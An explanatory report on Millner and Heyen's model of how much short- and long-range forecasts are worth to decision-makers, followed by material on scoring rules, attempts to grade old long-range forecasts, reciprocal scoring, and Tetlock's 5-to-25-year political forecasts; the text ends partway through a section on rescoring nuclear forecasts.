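# Millner and Heyen on short- and long-range forecasts, compared with the evidence on forecast accuracy

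## How the model values short- and long-range forecasts

A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the event it is about. Weather services, economists and demographers issue forecasts at many horizons, and the long-range ones are usually the least accurate. A forecast is valuable to its user only if it improves a decision, and someone who can change plans along the way may not need to know today what they can learn from a later forecast. Great uncertainty about the distant future may therefore not make long-range forecasts valuable, although many users ask for better ones, reasoning that they have the most to learn where they know least.

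Millner and Heyen (2021) use a mathematical model to answer that it need not. Their article, *Prediction*, was published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*. Antony Millner is an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Daniel Heyen was at ETH Zurich when it came out.

Millner and Heyen's main claim became more cautious over the years. In the abstract of the first version, *Valuing predictability* (2017), they wrote that short-run predictability "is often more important" than long-run predictability, but they changed this to "can be much more important" in the abstract of the published paper, *Prediction*. The paper's online appendix still has the same decision rule and formula for the value of accuracy as the full 2018 draft, and adds a proof that one of the optimisation problems has a single solution.

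In their 2018 draft of *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Some of Arrow's colleagues had to predict the weather a month ahead. The statisticians among them found that these forecasts did no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes." The general assumed that he needed forecasts because the future was uncertain, and the model is meant to separate uncertainty from the need for forecasts.

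### The decision problem

The model divides time into steps, each as long as the gap between one set of forecasts and the next, which might be a day for the weather and three months for inflation. Every step has a best choice, a number θ (theta) that the decision-maker does not know beforehand. For a firm that sells at the market price, θ is the output that would earn the most at that step's price, and the decision X is the output the firm chooses.

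Two things cost money. Missing the best choice costs half the squared distance between X and θ. Changing the decision has an adjustment cost, which rises with the square of the change. The loss in one step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X_{\text{new}}-\theta)^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}})^2$$

where α (alpha) sets how expensive adjustment is. The square in the second term matters a good deal. If the firm raises output by ten units at once, the squared change is 100, while ten changes of one unit each come to only 10. A firm that knows early what is coming can move gradually and save most of the cost. This gives long-range forecasts a head start, and Millner and Heyen accordingly describe the assumption as conservative: it works against their own conclusion.

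Later losses count for less than present ones. The discount factor β (beta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next step's payoff relative to this step's. At β = 0.95, a loss ten steps away counts about 60 percent as much as the same loss today.

The decision-maker begins with a prior belief about each future θ. Each belief is a bell curve with a mean and a precision, which is one divided by the variance, so a narrower curve is more precise. At the end of each time step, the decision-maker receives a new forecast for every future step. Each forecast equals the true θ plus a random error. The precision of that error depends only on the horizon and is written τ₁ for one step ahead, τ₂ for two steps, and so on. Together these precisions form the system's accuracy profile, which never changes. The model does not require precision to fall as the horizon lengthens, although measured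 accuracy generally does.

When a forecast of precision τ updates a belief of precision λ, the new belief has precision λ + τ, and its mean is the average of the old mean and the forecast, weighted by their precisions. An event ten steps away is forecast ten times before it happens, starting with precision τ₁₀ and ending with precision τ₁.

For the precisions to add up like this, the forecast errors must be independent of one another. Millner and Heyen also assume that the best choices in different steps are independent. This is unusual, because economists normally let this year's conditions carry over into the next. If conditions carry over, though, a forecast for one date also gives information about all the others, so no one could credit its value to a single horizon. Millner and Heyen's model also has no final step. A model that stopped after twenty steps would have twenty one-step forecasts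 and only one twenty-step forecast, which would bias the comparison.

### The best way to adjust

The best decision turns out to be a weighted average of the choice already in place and the conditions that the decision-maker expects:

$$X_{\text{new}}=a\,X_{\text{old}}+b_0\mu_0+b_1\mu_1+b_2\mu_2+\dots$$

Here μ₀ is the expected value of θ in the present step, μ₁ its expected value one step ahead, and so on. The weights add up to one, and they depend only on α and β:

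$$a=\frac{2\alpha}{S+\sqrt{S^2-4\beta\alpha^2}}\quad\text{with}\quad S=1+\alpha+\alpha\beta,\qquad b_t=\frac{a}{\alpha}(a\beta)^t$$

If adjustment is free, a is zero and the decision-maker considers only present conditions, because there is no reason to prepare for a change that will cost nothing to make later. As adjustment becomes extremely expensive, a approaches one and the decision-maker does not adjust, regardless of the forecasts.

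Between these extremes, future conditions affect the decision, but only those a few steps ahead matter much. Millner and Heyen regard α = 3 as already fairly large, since decisions then vary less than a tenth as much as the best choices do. With that α and β = 0.95, the formula gives a ≈ 0.576, so the inherited choice gets about 58 percent of the weight. Present conditions get 19 percent, conditions one step ahead 11 percent, and conditions two steps ahead 6 percent. Conditions nine or more steps ahead each get less than 0.1 percent, so even a fairly inflexible decision-maker has almost no use today for a forecast of them.

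### Accuracy at one horizon, taken alone

The decision rule uses only expected values, so a very unsure decision-maker acts the same way as a confident one with the same expectations. But less precise beliefs lead to a larger average loss. Forecasts are valuable because they reduce that loss, and Millner and Heyen derive an exact expression for the reduction as a function of the whole accuracy profile. The expression is hard to interpret because accuracy at one horizon changes the value of accuracy at another.

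They therefore begin by switching these interactions off. Suppose the decision-maker has no other forecasts, and ask what a very small amount of precision at horizon m is worth, compared with the same amount at a horizon of one step. The ratio is

$$R_m=\beta^{\,m-1}\times\left(\frac{1}{\phi}\right)^{m-1}\times\frac{1-(a^2\beta)^m}{1-a^2\beta}$$

and its three factors stand for discounting, prior uncertainty and early warning.

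Discounting lowers the value of long-range forecasts because they bear on later payoffs, but prior uncertainty raises it. The parameter φ (phi), which is at most 1, describes how quickly prior knowledge declines with distance. Each further step multiplies the squared precision of the prior, λ², by φ. The precision is squared because the loss depends on the variance, 1/λ, and a small increase in λ reduces the variance by 1/λ² per unit, so the same forecast helps more when the prior is less precise. Long-range forecasts also arrive earlier, so they can improve more decisions before the event. A forecast that arrives ten steps ahead can improve ten decisions, compared with only one for a forecast that arrives one step ahead.

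With α = 3, β = 0.95 and φ = 0.9 the factors come out as follows.

| Horizon in steps | Discounting | Prior uncertainty | Early warning | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.58 | 1.46 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 7.40 | 1.46 | 4.08 |

A ten-step forecast looks about 2.4 times as valuable as a one-step forecast, and the value keeps rising with distance whenever φ is below β. Early warning accounts for little of this increase. Its factor has almost stopped growing by the fifth step, and the rest of the increase comes from prior uncertainty growing faster than discounting reduces the forecast's value. If φ is 1, so that the distant future is no more uncertain than the near future, a ten-step forecast is worth 0.92 times as much as a one-step forecast, and the value peaks at three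 steps.

So a reasonable calculation supports the general's view. Millner and Heyen treat that calculation as a naive baseline because it leaves out all the forecasts still to come.

### What later forecasts do to the value of early ones

Suppose the prior has precision 1, and therefore variance 1. A long-range forecast of precision 1 raises the precision to 2 and halves the variance, a gain of 0.5. Now suppose that a short-range forecast of precision 9 will arrive before the decision in any case. The prior and the short-range forecast together give a precision of 10 and a variance of 0.1. Adding the long-range forecast raises the precision to 11 and lowers the variance to about 0.091. This gain of about 0.009 is less than a fiftieth of the gain from the long-range forecast alone.

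A long-range forecast could still be useful before newer forecasts replace it, because it lets the decision-maker start adjusting early. At α = 3 this benefit is small. Under the first-order formula, the decision made in the step when the event occurs accounts for 68 percent of the value of a ten-step forecast, and the last three decisions, including that one, account for 97 percent. By the time of those three decisions, at least seven newer forecasts of the same event have arrived.

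However, a good early forecast also reduces the value of a later one, since the two are substitutes. If two forecasts of the same event are equally precise, the earlier one is at least as valuable, because it can improve every decision that the later one can, and some before it. The model favours short horizons because events keep occurring, and one-step forecasts cover all of them, starting with the next. A system that was accurate only ten steps ahead would not reduce uncertainty about the next nine events.

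Lengthening the horizon by a step thus leaves one more near event without a forecast but improves one more early decision about each later event. These early decisions matter less the further ahead they are made. At α = 3, uncertainty about conditions one step ahead does 30 percent as much harm to a decision as uncertainty about present conditions. The figure falls to 9 percent two steps ahead and 3 percent three steps ahead. If adjustment is free, it is zero at every step ahead, and one-step forecasts can do everything that longer ones can. Someone who cares about only one distant event doesn't benefit from short-range forecasts covering more events, so for that person the case for them has to rest on their greater accuracy.

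### Dividing a budget of precision

To measure the balance with all the interactions included again, Millner and Heyen imagine a "predictability budget", a fixed total of precision that the decision-maker spreads over the horizons. Each unit of precision uses the same amount of the budget at every horizon, so the share that goes to a horizon indicates how much accuracy at that horizon matters. No formula gives the split, so they compute it numerically, with β = 0.95 and a total budget equal to the precision of the prior about present conditions.

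Most of the budget goes to horizons of one to four steps. Higher adjustment costs shift some of it to longer horizons, but horizons beyond ten steps get very little even when α is very large. The rate at which prior knowledge declines hardly affects the allocation. In the case where φ is below β, the budget also stays concentrated on short horizons, although the first-order formula would put all of it on the most distant horizon available.

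The result depends on the forecasts being informative relative to the prior. In a sensitivity analysis, Millner and Heyen make the prior about present conditions fifty times as precise as the whole budget. New forecasts then change beliefs so little that they barely reduce one another's value, and the first-order formula applies again. With φ = 1, practically the whole budget goes to the best horizon, and with φ = 0.9 it moves to more distant ones. They call a ratio of fifty unrealistic, arguing that priors and forecasts usually have about the same precision. That seems fair for weather or climate, where people's beliefs largely come from earlier forecasts, but it is a less safe assumption in fields where a new forecast adds little to what people already think.

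The model also assumes, for simplicity, that an extra unit of precision costs the same at every horizon. Millner and Heyen expected it to cost more at longer horizons in most cases, which would probably strengthen the conclusion. Better measurements of present conditions will often improve a short-range forecast, but long-range errors tend to come from a faulty understanding of how the system works, and correcting that may take a scientific breakthrough.

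Their first version also includes a worked example using real forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks. Between 1970 and 2015, these forecasts improved at every horizon, and their errors fell most at the longer ones. Millner and Heyen divided the resulting gain in value among horizons from 12 to 120 hours using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a joint gain among its contributors. For users with an α of 1 or less, much of the gain came from the modest improvements at short horizons. Improvements beyond 48 hours contributed significantly only when α was above about 4, and even then those beyond 96 hours made up less than 15 percent of the total. Discounting cannot explain this, because the rate was only about 5 percent a year and each step lasted half a day.

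Part of the explanation is that precision is one over the *squared* error, so a small cut in a small error can add more precision than a large cut in a large error. Reducing a typical error from 100 to 50 kilometres adds over thirteen times as much precision as reducing one from 600 to 200. A large improvement in kilometres may therefore be only a small gain in precision, which is what matters to the model's decision-maker.

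### Where the authors limit their claim

Millner and Heyen concede two main limits of their model. The loss is symmetric, and it depends only on the distance between the decision and the best choice. An error of a given size therefore causes the same loss in either direction, whether the year is calm or disastrous. Real losses are often lopsided. For example, a flood wall half a metre too high wastes some concrete, while one half a metre too low lets the river in. Information is also worth more when it is about states of the world that matter more, which the model cannot represent. Millner and Heyen treat their results as a baseline for symmetric losses and expect the lopsided cases to be hard to solve.

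The model is also limited by its assumption that the decision-maker does not influence the environment. This assumption suits individuals, firms and small countries better than actors large enough to change what they are trying to predict. Millner and Heyen use climate change as an example. A town adapting to a warmer climate can take the climate as given, but the world as a whole cannot do so when deciding how much to emit, because its emissions help determine the warming and the uncertainty about it.

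The value of long-range forecasts also depends on how the adjustment cost varies with the size of the change. If the cost is proportional to the change, a sudden move costs no more than a gradual one, and short-range forecasts can fully replace long-range ones. If every change instead carries a large fixed cost, people adjust rarely and in big jumps, and gradual preparation saves them nothing. Millner and Heyen could not solve this case, but they guess that discounting would largely determine which horizons matter, as it does for one-time decisions.

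The argument does not apply to decisions that cannot be revised. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), Millner said that measures of forecasting skill have to pass "through people's decision processes" before anyone can tell which improvements are worth the effort. A planner adapting to long-run change can usually revise the plan many times, using new information each time. The article contrasts this with a farmer, who chooses a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later if the weather turns out badly. The short-range forecast of precision 9 arrives after the farmer has planted, so the long-range forecast keeps its full value of 0.5.

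## How long-range forecasts are scored, and why most past ones cannot be

Millner and Heyen's model starts from an already measured accuracy profile. Measuring one requires past forecasts, their outcomes, and a rule that gives each forecast a numerical score based on its outcome. The two usual rules for yes-or-no questions are the Brier score and the log score.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

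| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The two rules differ most on rare events. If something unlikely happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance does only slightly worse on the Brier score than one who gave it 10 percent (0.98 against 0.81), but gets twice the penalty on the log score (4.6 against 2.3). The log score is therefore more informative when the difference between a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of disaster matters. Its drawback is that a single confident mistake can dominate a forecaster's total score, even over a long record, and a forecast of 0 percent for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

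Published Brier scores also use two scales. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), for example, adds up the squared gaps for all possible answers, so its scores run from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would in the table.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability given to the correct answer. This rule rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes that an event is 80 percent likely can expect 0.68 points for saying so but 0.8 points for claiming to be certain.

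With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after an honest forecast. The second is the penalty for reporting something else, and it is zero only when q equals p.

All proper scoring rules reward honesty, but they penalize different mistakes to different degrees, which can affect what forecasters learn. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), language models trained on five different proper rules forecast differently. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the smallest calibration error.

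### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

A good score can come from two separate abilities. Calibration is the ability to give probabilities that match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70 percent likely, about 70 percent of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 60 percent for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10 percent for the other 60, of which 6 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and scores 0.15. If the second forecaster had said 90 percent instead of 60 percent, the discrimination would be just as good, but overconfidence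 would raise the score to 0.186.

These scores mean little without a baseline. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when most of the events are rare. If only 5 percent of the events happen, someone who knows this base rate and predicts it every time scores 0.0475, and someone who always predicts no change with certainty scores 0.05. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on those questions does much better than someone who always says 50 percent, but worse than the other two. For quantities such as population, the natural baselines are the latest figure and a straight line through the recent trend.

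### Muehlhauser's search for a track record

The cleanest way to test long-range forecasting is to collect precise forecasts now and wait at least ten years. Muehlhauser, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried the quicker method of looking at old forecasts (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). He searched for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts, and found a few, all with serious limitations. He also collected old forecasting exercises to grade himself, but decided the results would probably not justify the effort. Finally, he commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier work had been unusually transparent.

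Many past long-range forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 included no standard of reliability. Another from the same year, of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, could mean one universal vaccine or wide use of several ordinary ones. Forecasts with specific figures and dates are easier to check, such as one from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, or one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

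Even a precise forecast may lack data to check it against. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources on the subject, but neither gave a figure for 2000, and it was not obvious what should count as a city.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90 percent. Forecasts rarely had a baseline for comparison either, so a high success rate might only show that the questions were easy. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the forecasts.

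The last two obstacles limit what anyone could learn from a good set of scores. Hardly any study had assigned methods at random, so if one method did better than another, the method might not be the reason. The questions and the forecasters' training may also have been too different from Open Philanthropy's for it to learn much about its own forecasts of grant results.

Muehlhauser concluded that it is "difficult to learn much of value from those exercises." This leaves open whether long-range forecasting works, because forecasts that nobody can grade are not evidence either way. He thought Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting avoided most of the seven problems, although only a few of their ten-year forecasts had come due by the time Tetlock published his results in 2005.

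### Two attempts to grade old forecasts

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted it as accurate if its average rating was in the top two categories. About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard, compared with around 80 percent of those about computers and communication. The experts gave some of their best ratings to business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

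Muehlhauser thought Albright's method was reasonable but doubted how much the 45 percent figure could show. He explained in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that nobody had polled other experts in 1967, so there is no way to know how surprising the correct forecasts were. Many of the forecasts were also vague, and the experts disagreed about them.

It is also unclear how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, and offered a second list of "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. Those odds imply probabilities of 17 to 83 percent, so Muehlhauser inferred that they put the first list above 83 percent. If they gave every item on the first list 90 percent and 45 percent came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than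 the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item 50 percent. On that reading they were badly overconfident, but the score is little evidence of their discrimination, since they gave every item on the list about the same chance.

Muehlhauser commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which took 769 forecasts from reports by organisations such as NASA and the United Nations, all looking at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team could verify only 435. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still count. Excluding 12 outliers, the success rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 37 percent beyond that. Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21 percent of the time.

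The success rate did not fall as the horizon lengthened, but the margin for error grew. A thirty-year forecast could be nine years out and still succeed, so equal success rates imply larger errors in years. The forecasts also beat the 21 percent baseline, but that figure comes from an imaginary guesser who picks dates at random. A real forecaster would not use it as a baseline, and Muehlhauser did not find it convincing.

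Mullins's claim that every forecasting method beats guessing is weaker still. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and tested for evidence that it was worse. Expert opinion succeeded 17 percent of the time, less often than guessing would have. With 58 forecasts, the shortfall could have been bad luck, so the test did not reject her assumption, and she counted expert opinion among the methods that beat guessing.

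Muehlhauser's main complaint was that she treated every forecast as a prediction of *when* something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that NASA would have for deep-space communication in 1985, but she graded it "wrong by 13 years" because the antennas had already been in place in 1972. A forecast that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000 has no date of first occurrence.

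An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), did find that forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Of the nine forecast characteristics tested, only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference. This is compatible with Mullins's result, since Fye and colleagues compared long horizons with short ones, while Mullins compared long horizons with even longer ones.

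### Scoring without waiting for the outcome

Forecasters who must wait decades for a score have little reason to work hard, and for some questions a promised reward is useless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a firm that will pay its adviser for a forecast of the firm's bankruptcy only after the quarter ends. The adviser will get nothing if the firm fails, so does best to say the risk is zero.

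Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close they come to the other group's median answer. If the other group is skilled and trying to answer correctly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one.

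Forecasters could all settle on a lazy answer. Asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, three forecasters could all say zero and all collect the prize. Karger and colleagues reply that this agreement would not hold if everybody knows that at least one of them always does the work, and expects anyone else who does the work to reach the same answer.

They tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to make ten forecasts, less than four weeks ahead, on subjects such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly chose some to compete for a prize for the best Brier scores and others for a prize for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate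 and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for Brier scores did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters.

Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting the forecasts of people much more skilled than themselves, whereas the proposal is for equally skilled groups to predict each other. He also doubts that experts would share private information. A forecaster who has read an obscure report does better to ignore it if the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team is unlikely to miss the report. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that they all miss it. This argument works for facts that are merely hard to find, but much less well for a way of thinking that almost nobody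 shares.

Agreement between the groups also does not show that they are right. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of experienced forecasters estimate US COVID-19 deaths under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for the year's deaths without any new policy was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Both teams shared this error, and a reciprocal score cannot detect shared errors. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, compares the method to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the contestant that the other judges will pick.

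*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scores AI forecasters against the combined forecasts of other models, and reports that these scores correlate strongly with scores based on real outcomes. As with the earlier work, this can be checked only for questions whose outcomes are known. No one has tested whether forecasters who are good at predicting each other over four weeks are also good at predicting events over thirty years, although the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for such long-range questions.

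### From scores to an accuracy profile

The score of a published forecast normally reflects everything the forecaster has learned so far, while each precision in Millner and Heyen's accuracy profile measures only the information that is new at that horizon. The following conversion is this report's own derivation from their updating rule.

Take a quantity such as next year's inflation, and suppose that forecasters report their current estimate at every step, before that step's new information arrives. Their precision at each horizon is one divided by their mean squared error, provided that they don't lean systematically high or low. Since precisions add up in the model, the new information is the gain between one report and the next:

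$$\tau_h=P_{h-1}-P_h$$

where P is the precision of the report and h the number of steps left. If the mean squared error is 4 five steps ahead and 2 four steps ahead, the precisions are 0.25 and 0.5, so the five-step forecast added 0.25. It arrived after the first report and before the second. If the reports come out *after* each step's new information instead, the same gain belongs to the four-step forecast.

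Entering 0.25 and 0.5 directly into the model would count the older information twice. The 0.25 in the first report also includes what people knew before any forecasts were made. If the base rate alone would give a mean squared error of 5, and so a precision of 0.2, then all the forecasts made six or more steps ahead together added only 0.05 to the precision.

The subtraction makes sense only if the reports concern the same quantity. Comparing ten-year forecasts of population with one-year forecasts of elections would confuse the effect of the horizon with the difficulty of the question. The errors in each new piece of information must also be independent, and forecasters must give each piece the right weight. As a partial check on this, the average squared revision between two reports should equal the fall in the mean squared error, which is 2 in the example. If it doesn't, the forecasters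 are probably overreacting or underreacting to news.

Estimating precision also takes a lot of data. With 50 independent events and bell-shaped errors, each estimate is typically off by about a fifth, and a true gain of 0.25 could easily come out as 0.15 or 0.35.

Yes-or-no forecasts fit the model less well. For a calibrated forecaster, the average Brier score equals the average remaining variance, so a fall from 0.21 to 0.15 measures a reduction in uncertainty. But precisions add up in the model because it represents beliefs as normal distributions. Probabilities don't combine that way, so calculating one over the Brier score at each of two horizons and taking the difference doesn't give the precision of the new information. Reciprocal scores can't provide a profile, because they measure a forecast's distance from another group's answer, not from the outcome. Kahn and Wiener's list can't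 either, because it has no later forecasts of the same innovations to compare with the originals.

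## How accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens

Much of the evidence on how the accuracy of political forecasts changes with the horizon comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. He began collecting probability forecasts from specialists in the 1980s and published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### Political forecasts at one to five years

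Each specialist made forecasts about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. They considered about 17 outcomes per country, such as the ruling party's majority, economic growth and defence spending. Most questions had three possible answers, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the specialists gave each answer a probability. By 2005 Tetlock could score the short-term forecasts, which looked one or two years ahead, and the long-term ones, most of which looked three to five years ahead.

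The scores that Muehlhauser reproduced in his review for Open Philanthropy show that the accuracy of Tetlock's experts declined only a little as the horizon lengthened. Tetlock suggested a larger decline in 2015, when he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner that accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out." People often go further and say that the experts did no better than chance, or than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

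| Forecasts | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Specialists, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-specialists, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-specialists, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

A discrimination score of 0.027 means the forecasts accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes, and a score of 0.021 means about 13 percent. Specialists lost about a fifth of their discrimination at the longer horizons, and non-specialists lost less than a tenth.

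The result of the comparison with the chimpanzee is probably due more to calibration. In the standard breakdown of the Brier score, a forecaster's lead over someone who always predicts the base rate equals discrimination minus calibration error. The specialists' lead was 0.004 in the short term and −0.005 in the long term. They could tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but their probabilities were far enough off to cancel this advantage. However, the base rates were calculated after the event, so no forecaster could have known them exactly, which makes them a much harder baseline to beat than chance.

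### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The book did not settle whether anyone can forecast more than five years ahead. But as a side project, Tetlock had also asked some forecasters about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of those periods ended in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate their forecasts were.

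In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second counted as nuclear specialists because they had worked on the subject, and nine in the second counted as border specialists. The others were well-educated generalists.

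India and Pakistan met the nuclear criterion in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds of questions but about India only in 1988, so the criterion was met in five of 42 questions over 25 years, or 12 percent. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23 percent.

| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Brier score from always predicting the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
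|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists averaged a score of 0.034 across all three horizons, and the generalists averaged 0.057. Nearly all the difference came from discrimination. In their 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 percent to the rest, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. Their forecasts above 50 percent were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists.

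On border changes, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be luck. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough that a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to three commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) discuss the political scientist Daniel Treisman's more general proposal that expertise should help most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. Borders change for too many different reasons to fit this rule.

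Error grew with the horizon on both topics, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for the nuclear topic. These raw scores are a little misleading, because a longer window gives more time for something to happen, which raises the base rate. Even someone who knew the base rate exactly would have about 0.08 more error at 25 years than at 5 on each topic. The nuclear specialists were not visibly more accurate than this baseline at 5 years, but had half its error at 25. Forecasters on borders had about a third less error than the baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

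The results are similar for the area under the curve (AUC), a measure that does not depend on the base rate. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. As the horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for nuclear specialists, from 0.93 to 0.89 for generalists on the same questions, and from 0.86 to 0.75 on questions about borders.

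### How much the 25-year result can bear

Each 25-year forecast covered any event within 25 years, and most of the nuclear events came early. Pakistan tested its weapons a year after the 1997 forecasts, and North Korea nine years after them. Only one of the five events that counted at 25 years happened more than ten years after the forecast. That was North Korea's test, which came 18 years after a 1988 forecast made by just four specialists. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that specialists could tell which countries would remain without nuclear weapons for 25 years than that they could foresee a change 15 or 20 years away.

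Borders are a better test of distant change, since four of the nine events came after the first ten years. The forecasts for those four were unimpressive. The generalists' averages imply probabilities of at most about 35 percent for them, if everyone followed the instruction not to give a 25-year probability lower than their 10-year one.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the other flaws. The samples were small, the forecasters largely classified themselves as specialists or not, and they had about a minute per country. They also had to choose from 11 probabilities, spaced ten points apart, and Tetlock told them to round anything closer to 0 than to 10 percent down to 0. As a result, 65 percent of answers were zero. Rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it removes the difference between a 4 percent risk and no risk, which the log score depends on.

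The statistical tests also make the evidence look larger than it is. The comparison of nuclear specialists with generalists uses 126 combinations of question and horizon, but only ten contain an event, and Pakistan accounts for five of them.

Part of the fall in individual accuracy at 25 years came from random differences between forecasters, which averaging their answers can remove. Averaging improved accuracy most at that horizon, where a simple average slightly outperformed a more complex method designed to combine different people's private information.

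### Rescoring under an imagined nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put it at 5 percent within 10 years and 11 percent within 25, while the others said 13 and 18 percent. No one used a nuclear weapon in combat, so the specialists had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06.

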